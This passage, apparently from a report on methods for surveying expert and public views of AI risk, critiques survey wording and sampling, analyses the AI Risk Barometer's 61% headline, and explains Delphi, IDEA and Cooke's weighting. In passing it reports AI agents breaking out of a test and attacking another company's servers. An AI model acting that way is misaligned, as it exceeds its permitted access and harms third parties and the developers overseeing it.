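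Grace and colleagues did a good deal to support that assumption. They paid participants, limited what researchers could learn about the survey's subject before deciding to take part, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, which would distort the results if such people were especially keen to answer. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Even if all of them gave extinction a probability of at least 10%, excluding them would lower the 47% only to about 41%.

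Other surveys had clearer problems. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the people who answered a 2019 survey worked in universities more often than those who did not answer, and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. An invitation can also put people off. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints the letter Müller and Bostrom sent for a survey in 2012 and 2013, which told researchers that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. Researchers who thought the subject foolish had good reason not to reply. Müller and Bostrom recognized this risk and wrote that the answers would reflect researchers' views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion".

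The bias does not necessarily exaggerate the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that people enthusiastic about AI's potential may also be more eager to answer. They may expect fast progress without expecting disaster.

Response rates are hard to compare because surveys calculate them differently. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), surveyors approached randomly chosen people at three AI conferences, and 40.4% of those who agreed to give an email address completed the survey. That rate leaves out people who refused on the spot. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the share of invited people who started their survey, but the responses they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited.

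### Knowledge and concern

Field's survey shows why it matters what kind of knowledge qualifies someone as an expert. Among his 111 respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. The gap was larger on whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for controlling AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

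Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and safety researchers learn safety terms as part of their job. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, which were three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. None had a statistically significant effect on people's views. This is weak evidence against the idea that reading causes concern, since the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got past that stage of the survey.

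Whatever the cause, organisers who select experts for their knowledge of safety concepts should expect a more worried panel than those who select for engineering skill. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew less than the others about some areas of machine learning, so neither group was better informed in every area.

### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same question about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two dates were 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks. In the December 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098.

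Nobody knows why the gap between the two dates is so large. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A labour ministry that saw only one of the dates would not know how much it depended on the wording.

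Forecasts depend even on whether a question asks for years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. The forecast for machines that can do every task reached a 50% chance in 17 years when respondents gave years and in 34 years when they gave probabilities.

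These effects distort comparisons over time less, as long as the questions stay the same. In 2022 the two formats combined gave a 50% chance in 37 years, so even the later of the 2023 forecasts was earlier than the 2022 forecast. Between those surveys, AI Impacts expanded its list from two venues to six. That could have changed the result by itself, but researchers from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the rest.

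The extinction question came in three main versions, each given to different people. The most general asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. Another asked about the same outcome within the next 100 years, and 41% gave at least 10%. The third asked only about disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI. The general question includes these disasters, so their probability should be no higher, but 51% gave at least 10%. The four-point difference from the general version could be due to chance. Still, many people seem to find a disaster more likely when the question describes how it would happen.

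Respondents were less pessimistic when the question also listed good outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked everyone to suppose that machines could do every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run results, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities, because doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Their own survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, fewer than named misuse, misinformation or lost jobs. This is compatible with AI Impacts' findings, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern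 various scenarios deserved, and false information came first. A minister choosing a topic for a public campaign would learn more from the question about worries, but the answers cannot show whether a risk is above or below 5%.

### The form of the number

Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to the answer format. Karger and others asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI, and showed some of them the odds of other rare events as examples. Those who saw the examples gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they have more training with numbers, but did not test this.

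Medians can also mislead when people give round numbers. The median for the general extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the survey of December 2024, while the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, the share of people giving at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median from one popular round number to the next. Part of the change may come from who took part, because the response rate fell from about 15% to 10%.

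### Rewriting a vague question

Experts should be asked for the probability of a specific event. "Is AI a catastrophic risk?" is nearly useless as a survey question, because an expert who puts the probability at 1% and another who puts it at 60% could both say yes. "How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe?" would get a number from each expert, but they could be imagining different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in financial losses as examples of catastrophic outcomes. An event can meet the financial threshold without coming close to the other, as Hurricane Katrina did when it caused more than $100bn of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. The official is considering a rule against cyberattacks, so the question should be about a cyberattack that does at least $100bn of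 damage, and it should list what counts as damage.

The question also needs an end date, or no one can ever show that the answer was wrong. The period here should be the ten years used in the worked example.

AI's part in the attack is harder to define. Within a few years nearly every attacker may use AI for something, if only to translate emails, and "an attack involving AI" would then cover almost any attack. The question can be limited to attacks where a named agency finds that AI discovered or exploited the weaknesses that let the attackers in. Forecasts can then be checked against the agency's findings, but they do not isolate the marginal risk from AI, which the official would have to ask about separately.

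Experts also need to know which policies to assume. If they expect the government to require security tests, they may give a low probability of harm, which an official could mistake for evidence that the tests are unnecessary. It is better to ask the question twice, first assuming there is no such rule and then assuming there is one. The difference between the answers is an estimate of the rule's effect, though it can't be checked directly because only one of the assumptions will come true.

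Finally, respondents should be free to write any percentage, including decimals. A box marked "0–10%" would hide the very thing the official wants to know. If the organisers want to include examples of rare events, they can show them to a random half of the respondents and measure the effect. The finished question might read:

> Assume that the government does not require AI developers to pass a security test before release. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that a single cyberattack between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036 will cause at least $100bn of damage in this country, and that the national cyber security agency will report by the end of 2038 that AI found or exploited the weaknesses used? Damage means repair costs and lost output in the first year after the attack, at 2026 prices.

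A carefully worded question still needs a pilot, a trial with a few people like the intended respondents. According to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts tested its new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. In a pilot of the cyberattack question, somebody might ask whether an attack on a foreign cloud company counts if it shuts down banks at home, or whether ten break-ins by the same group count as one attack. The organisers can then clarify these points before sending the survey to hundreds of experts, who would otherwise interpret the question in different ways.

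A pilot can also show which disagreements deserve a larger study. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. They asked for predictions under several hypothetical scenarios, partly to find where experts disagreed most. Eighteen people are enough for that, but far too few to estimate what a whole profession believes.

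If no such attack has happened by 2036, the official will still have little evidence about whether 3% or 8% was the better answer. The official should therefore also ask the same experts about smaller and earlier events, such as an attack that does at least $1bn of damage by the end of 2028. These questions will be settled sooner. They can also help the official spot careless answers immediately, because an attack of at least $1bn must be at least as likely as a $100bn attack over the same period and under the same conditions.

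### Signs of a poor survey

The most serious warning sign is a report that describes a different question from the one respondents answered. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that its expert panel gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. But as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out, the panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. A panellist who was certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and that most would choose something slower would also have answered 23%. One commenter on the blogger titotal's post about the error also suspected that the survey's baseline scenario assumed faster progress than the panellists would have predicted unprompted.

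A question that uses one vague word to qualify another is also a bad sign. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. A risk is already a possibility of harm, so the respondents were rating the plausibility of a possibility, and no later event could prove them right or wrong. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

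Readers should also be wary of surveys that give no response rate, do not say how they found their experts, or combine several professions into one headline percentage. Even a survey that is open about its methods can draw criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for how it framed the extinction question, and linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was. AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymised data, and its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduced open-source code for reanalysing the answers. Critics can use the data and code to test how much the results depend on the method of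 analysis, but testing the framing would require a new survey with different questions.

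## Measuring perceived risk: the AI Risk Barometer and public surveys

A survey of officials can be useful even if they are wrong about the risk, because they act on what they believe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that many conflicts arise less from real clashes of interest than from leaders misreading their situation and one another. A government that takes its neighbour's arms purchases as preparation for an attack may start arming too, even if the neighbour bought them only out of fear. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI. A defence ministry might rely on AI to interpret radar warnings if it overrates the technology, or leave water companies exposed to AI-assisted attacks if it underrates it.

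Their report presents the first survey from the AI Risk Barometer, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The survey covers perceived risk among people who have helped run US national security.

### Compton's question

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) launched the barometer in October 2025 with the support and partnership of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. According to the project's web page, *AI Risk Barometer*, there was little research on how national security officials perceive advanced AI or how much risk they would accept for its benefits.

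The survey was inspired by the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to consider whether the first atomic bomb explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In the foreword to the survey report, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan write that Compton had to put a number on the odds and then decide whether to proceed. They wanted to find a "Compton Constant" for AI.

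They do not give Compton's own number. Popular accounts usually put it at about three in a million, but the evidence for this is thin. Writers generally trace the figure to a 1959 magazine interview, where it seems to have been the highest risk Compton would have accepted, not his estimate of the risk. IST asked its respondents for both. The comparison is also imperfect because physicists could use what they knew about nuclear reactions to calculate whether a fire would spread through the air. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, so IST could only ask people what they believed.

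### Who answered

IST began writing the questions in January 2026 with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, which employs two of the report's four authors. IST tested the questions on its own staff and outside specialists, then invited 350 people to take the survey. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 of them completed it. The survey had over 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered each respondent $150. Most people answered online, but 16 answered in an interview.

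The respondents were unusually senior. Of the 111, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. At the launch event, Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said her organisation had found such people very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

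IST found participants through its professional networks and then asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling). In an appendix on limitations, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this convenience sample probably contains too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue. Of the respondents, 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. The results are therefore weak evidence about the average diplomat or army officer, and no evidence about officials in other countries. Reiner and Shanahan claim in the foreword that the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample does not remove this kind of bias.

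The appendix mentions several other weaknesses. All respondents saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured options near the top. The 16 people who spoke to an interviewer may have given more respectable answers than they would have in private. Many questions were optional, so percentages for different questions are based on different numbers of respondents.

IST asked respondents for the years by which advanced AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. According to an appendix on data checking, 19 of the 111 respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90% date before the 50% date. IST corrected the order for two who had reversed the list and kept only the middle year for the other 17. About one respondent in six was therefore either confused by the format or in a hurry, which is a reason for caution about the other probabilities in the survey.

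### What they believed

When IST asked respondents for the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%, and 39% chose the gradual handover of human decisions to AI. The most common answers to what the country's defences lacked were a fast enough response (59%) and legal frameworks (48%).

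Respondents also expected rapid progress. Their median best guess for the arrival of "AGI-like" systems, which IST defined as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032. For systems far beyond that level it was 2038, although 20 people said those would never arrive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the first date is close to professional forecasters' predictions, and conclude that the coming leap is large enough for different groups to see. But people who work on AI policy read those forecasts, so the agreement may only show that respondents believe the forecasters.

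The median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but few people gave an answer close to that. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters at both ends, so the median makes a divided group look moderately worried.

It is also unclear exactly what they were worried about. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release adds that humans would have no way to regain control, which would be much worse. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company's servers, as happened in July 2026, is outside human control for a time, but its developer can still shut it down.

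Fewer respondents expected mass deaths. Of those who answered, 26% gave a probability of at least 10% to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40% gave at least 5%. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. If the same people answered the questions about control and catastrophe, at least 24% of them gave loss of control a probability of 33% or more and catastrophe less than 10%. They may think AI could escape control without killing millions, or may have understood "outside human control" broadly.

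Some results come from much smaller groups. Only 42 people answered the optional questions on cybersecurity. Of these, 88% expected AI to bring large improvements in defence, but 57% thought it would favour attackers in the near term. Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, so each person counted for four percentage points. These small sample sizes are easy to overlook. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their summary that respondents lacked confidence that operators could regain control of an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, but that question was part of the cybersecurity section, and the most common answer, from 48%, was that it "depends entirely on implementation".

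One result may be a mistake. IST asked respondents to rate their concern about several diplomatic risks from one to five. More than a third gave a five to the lack of international norms for military AI, but nobody gave a five to any of the others. This is hard to believe in a group that disagreed about so much else, so IST should check whether the form or the analysis dropped the fives for the other risks.

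### The 61% headline

IST asked respondents how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was by 2050, and how high a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. According to the press release, which led with this comparison, 61% put the probability at or above the highest risk they thought society should tolerate.

Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a concrete answer to both questions. The table shows their answers, with the numbers of people worked out from the published percentages.

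| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to one or both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

The 61% is therefore 34 people, fewer than a third of participants. The executive summary says that the figure covers only those who answered both questions, but the press release leaves this out.

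The nine people in the second row are a problem too, because respondents chose ranges, not exact numbers. Somebody who thought the risk was 2% and would accept up to 4% could have picked "one to under five percent" both times, even though their estimate was within their limit. Only the 25 people in the first row definitely considered the risk too high, and they are not a majority even of the 56. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report the correct numbers in their detailed findings, but their summary says that "most" respondents think the risk already exceeds their personal threshold, and a chart heading in the appendix makes the same claim.

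We don't know what the other 55 would have said. Some of them declined to name an acceptable risk. Of those who answered that question, 24% said they were too uncertain. They may have thought that no such number makes sense, or that any risk was too much. Depending on the views of the 55, the true share of the 111 who put the risk at or above their limit could be anywhere from 31% to 80%. Even if the 56 were a random sample of American security officials, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so the share among all such officials could be just under half.

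Even if a solid majority of respondents expected more risk than they would accept, that would not mean most wanted the United States to stop. The estimate covers catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, while the question about acceptable risk concerns the pursuit of American leadership. A respondent might accept a 5% risk, expect 10%, and think it would be 12% if China were ahead. This person expects more risk than they would accept, but would probably want the United States to keep competing. To find out what respondents wanted, IST would have had to ask how much they thought pursuing American leadership adds to the risk.

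IST asked directly about the balance between speed and safety in AI development. The largest group (38%) chose "balanced", 32% preferred safety and 29% preferred speed. Reiner and Shanahan describe this balance as "already tilted toward caution", but only about three more people preferred safety than preferred speed.

The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that at least 25 people with national security experience believe AI poses a greater risk of catastrophe than society should accept. This would be news to a minister who had assumed that only activists and worried scientists thought so. The group is also far from agreeing on a limit. Among those who answered, 35% would accept only a risk of less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. No official could base a legal threshold on such answers, and a larger survey might not help, because the disagreement is partly about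 values.

### The funder's interest

FLI has strong views on what governments should do. In October 2025, the month the barometer began, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. FLI's Hamza Chaudhry said in IST's press release that the survey "should serve as a wake up call for policymakers". Mauro reports that at the launch event Chaudhry asked policymakers to give poorly funded cyber defenders access to the best AI tools, discuss AI in detail with China, and use the powers the executive already has.

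According to the report's statement of independence, the authors are solely responsible for the analysis and recommendations, and IST and its supporters do not determine the conclusions. This assurance is useful, but a funder can also influence a survey through the choice of questions, and FLI was a partner in the project. However, the report includes results that are of little use to a campaign, such as the low estimates for extinction and the small share (12%) who would strongly prioritise safety. There is no sign that anybody interfered with the answers.

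The publicity described the results less accurately than the report did. According to the press release, "33% expected" AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, although the median respondent thought it was twice as likely not to happen. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who also spoke, said that 70% of respondents believed AI was already increasing the risk of biological weapons. Only 33% believed this, and another 37% expected AI to increase the risk within two or three years.

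People often make such mistakes when they summarise numbers aloud or in a hurry. But each of these made the respondents sound more alarmed than they were, so the detailed findings are a safer source for anyone citing the survey. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive wrote a more restrained account, which concentrated on slow responses, gaps in the law and the government's dependence on industry for expertise, and did not mention the 61%. It described the survey as a snapshot of the "fears and expectations" behind policy debates, which is a fair description of what a risk barometer can provide.

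### One reading

IST has run the AI Risk Barometer only once so far and would need to repeat it to show whether concern is rising. Several respondents wrote that they had recently shortened their forecasts, but people's memories of their earlier opinions are less reliable than a record made at the time.

IST stopped collecting answers on 15 July 2026, just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the results. She is probably right, but without a second reading we can't measure by how much. Respondents were also reacting to different news during the eleven weeks of fieldwork, since some had already answered when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June.

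Suppose IST repeats the survey in 2027 with 111 new people, and the share who give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance rises from 26% to 35%. Chance alone could produce such a rise. Even with random samples, the share would have to reach about 38% before the change was statistically significant. With snowball sampling, the new respondents might also belong to a more worried circle of acquaintances.

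IST could avoid much of this by asking the same 111 people the same questions again, in the same order. It could then see how many had changed their minds, and in which direction. Some people would drop out, and those who remained might be the most interested, so it would help to compare the two groups' first answers. A new group, recruited in the same way, could show whether taking part in the first survey had affected people's views.

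### What the public thinks

Surveys of the general public have longer records. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked a standing panel designed to represent American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. The latest survey had 3,488 respondents, so chance cannot explain the 15-point rise. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years, but concern has kept growing among younger adults. Pew collected the latest answers in June 2026, so the July incidents did not affect them.

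Two polls from 2026 cannot reliably show whether those incidents changed public opinion, because they asked different questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February said AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after a summer of alarming news, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two shares are almost the same, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the October poll chose one of the three speeds. Excluding the unsure respondents raises Pew's figure to 75%, which would suggest that concern fell.

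Wording has an even larger effect when the subject is human extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A few weeks later, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Opinion almost certainly did not change that much in a few weeks. The polls asked different questions, and a person can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore each accurately cite a poll that seems to support their view.

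None of these polls asked for a probability, so their results cannot be compared directly with an expert's estimate of, say, 1% or 10%. They are better evidence of what voters want done. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and in the AP-NORC poll about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

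### Researchers and the public

AI researchers are far more optimistic about the technology than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and compared their answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers believed AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public did.

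The public and the researchers were much closer on harms. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as their top three. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while the researchers chose less social contact. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, although those based in Britain did not differ substantially from the rest.

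O'Donovan and colleagues describe two other surveys that fit this pattern. A 2025 Pew study of 1,013 AI experts found them more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Bao and others surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Many scientists are therefore positive about AI because they expect more benefit from it, not because they think it is safe.

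Security practitioners differ from both groups. Most of IST's respondents put the risk of extinction below 1%, while the median in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was 10%. Part of the gap arises because IST asked only about extinction within 50 years, whereas AI Impacts' general question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no time limit. The two groups may also disagree about the risk itself, but nobody can say by how much until both answer the same question.

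### Why the groups differ

People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Dangers that stand out in the news or in a person's work can therefore seem more likely than they are. Security officials spend their careers thinking about adversaries, which probably helps explain why they put misuse first. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Los Angeles Times that he mainly worried about losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*. His fear for his job could be well founded even if a vivid image strengthened it, and a risk that nobody can picture may be just as serious.

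Knowledge also affects how people perceive risk, but knowing more does not reliably make them calmer. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely to use ChatGPT as older people, according to the Pew Research Center, yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Using a chatbot may, however, teach people little about cyberattacks or biological weapons. The kind of expertise also matters. Hopkins said at IST's launch that security practitioners agreed more about AI's contribution to biological weapons than the biologists she talks to, including those with laboratory experience. Estimating the risk requires knowing both how hard it is to grow a pathogen and keep it alive, which biologists know, and who is trying to do so, which security officials may know better.

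People with access to the same facts can disagree about risk because their values differ. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives, although both groups had lived through the same AI progress. They may trust different sources, or liberals may have become more suspicious of AI as President Trump opposed regulating it, though the poll does not test either explanation. Similarly, in the ABC News poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called economic inequality a high risk of AI's growth. Some Republicans may doubt that AI will increase inequality, and others may expect it to but mind less.

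A gap in perceived risk between two groups does not show which is right. Suppose that AI will make 95% of people slightly richer and put the other 5% out of work. A researcher could conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a truck driver could conclude the opposite, without either making a factual error. Where they disagree about facts, such as the probability of a large cyberattack, the researcher may know more about the models but also has a career that depends on them. The driver has no such interest but may know only what was on the news.

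Agreement between groups doesn't prove they are right either. Researchers and the British public both put disinformation among the top three harms of AI. They may both be right, but they follow much of the same news, and if that news has exaggerated the problem, both will have made the same mistake.

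## Running a Delphi study and combining the answers

Suppose five security specialists answer the official's question about a $100bn cyberattack within ten years, and their probabilities are 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50% (invented figures). The security test is worth its cost if the probability is above 5%, so only two of the five answers are high enough to justify the rule. The official could invite all five to a meeting, but junior people often defer to senior ones, and the first person to name a number can influence everyone else. Averaging the answers without discussion avoids these problems, but it wouldn't reveal if one specialist had misread the question or knew something the others didn't.

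Expert elicitation methods are designed to let experts learn from one another without pushing them to agree. The best known is the Delphi study, an anonymous survey run in several rounds. Between rounds, experts see the group's answers and reasons, and they may then revise their own.

### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early study, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the fifth questionnaire the answers were much closer together.

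Before the first round, the organisers choose the panel, pilot the questions, and decide how many rounds to hold and what will count as agreement. If they defined agreement after seeing the results, they could pick a definition that the results already met.

In the first round, each expert privately gives a probability and their reasons. The organisers then chart all the answers and collect the reasons, leaving out the names. On the cyberattack question, the specialist who answered 50% might have written that most of the country's banks and hospitals rely on the same few cloud companies. The one who answered 0.1% might have pointed out that NotPetya, a notoriously destructive attack in 2017, did only about $10bn of damage worldwide.

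In the second round, everyone reads this material and answers the same question again. Some people change their answers because they had misunderstood the question, for example by counting damage in other countries, and others because they learn a fact or find an argument convincing. The organisers usually ask anyone whose answer is still far from the group's to explain why. A third round repeats the process with the new answers. The study ends after the planned number of rounds or when the answers have almost stopped changing.

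In a 1999 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than either a simple average of first answers or an ordinary group discussion. Many of those experiments used students and questions with answers in an almanac, so they are weaker evidence of how well Delphi works for experts judging an unprecedented cyberattack.

Experts can also move towards the group's view simply because others hold it. In a study published in 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant falsely told a panel that it had rated an unpopular item highly, and the panel's later ratings of the item rose. Organisers should therefore ask people who change their answers what persuaded them.

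Agreement can grow even when nobody changes their mind, if dissenters are more likely to drop out. In a hypothetical panel of 100 experts, 30 disagree with the majority. If half of the dissenters and a tenth of the others leave before the last round, 15 of the remaining 78 disagree, and dissent appears to have fallen from 30% to 19%. Comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed would reveal that dissenters had dropped out more often.

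### The Policy Delphi

Whether the government should require a security test depends partly on values. Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi for such questions in 1970. Its organisers try to draw out the full range of options and objections rather than bring the panel to a consensus.

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) describe a Policy Delphi on the future of AI regulation in Europe. In spring 2024 they invited 203 policymakers, academics and people from think tanks, campaign groups and industry, and 29 took part over two rounds. The experts rated how likely and how desirable several possible developments were, such as new citizen panels on AI. They considered citizen participation and international coordination very desirable but unlikely, a difference that a survey asking for only one of the two ratings would have missed.

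The written comments were at least as useful as the ratings. Respondents rated the risks of AI similarly, but their comments showed that some were worried about nearer-term harms to society and others about humanity's long-term survival.

Ojanen and colleagues departed from the usual procedure by showing the panel only general findings from the first round and by letting new people join in the second. Only 12 experts answered both rounds, so the study provides little evidence about whether the experts found each other's arguments convincing. Just two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, and the researchers accept that this may have exaggerated the panel's faith in formal regulation. An official considering the security test would want more developers on the panel, since developers would know best how the test might go wrong.

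### The IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts discuss the question directly with one another. Mark Burgman and colleagues in Australia developed the protocol, and ecologists have used it to estimate quantities such as the chance that a species will decline.

Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest, and then a best guess. Thinking about both extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss why the answers differ, in a meeting, on a call or by email. They compare evidence and clear up ambiguities in the wording, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these second estimates mathematically, often by taking the mean.

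Experts who talk to each other can clear up a misunderstanding in a few minutes, while a Delphi study might need a whole round. They can also cross-examine each other. But they usually know who is speaking, so a famous professor or a forceful general may still sway the group. The private second estimate limits this influence but cannot remove it. Good discussion also becomes difficult with more than about 20 people. For the cyberattack question, the official might use IDEA with a dozen specialists who can examine each other's scenarios in detail, and a Delphi study to reach a hundred.

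### Cooke's classical model

Organisers of Delphi studies usually give every expert the same weight, although some experts are better judges than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by their performance. In his "classical model", experts also answer test questions about quantities whose values the organisers know but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

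The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall in the bottom interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the top one. Call these expected shares pᵢ, and call the shares that actually occur over N test questions sᵢ. Cooke measures the mismatch between them as

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Analysts find it by comparing 2N × D to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

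For example, suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For the first expert, one true value falls in the bottom interval, four in each of the two middle intervals, and one in the top, so the calibration score is 0.83. The second expert gives much narrower ranges, and six of the ten true values fall outside them, three on each side. This expert scores only 0.002, because a well-calibrated expert would be very unlikely to get such a result.

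Calibration alone would reward experts for giving sensible but very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, analysts take a range slightly wider than one that covers every expert's numbers and the true value. If rᵢ is the share of this range that lies in each of the expert's four intervals, the score for that question is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

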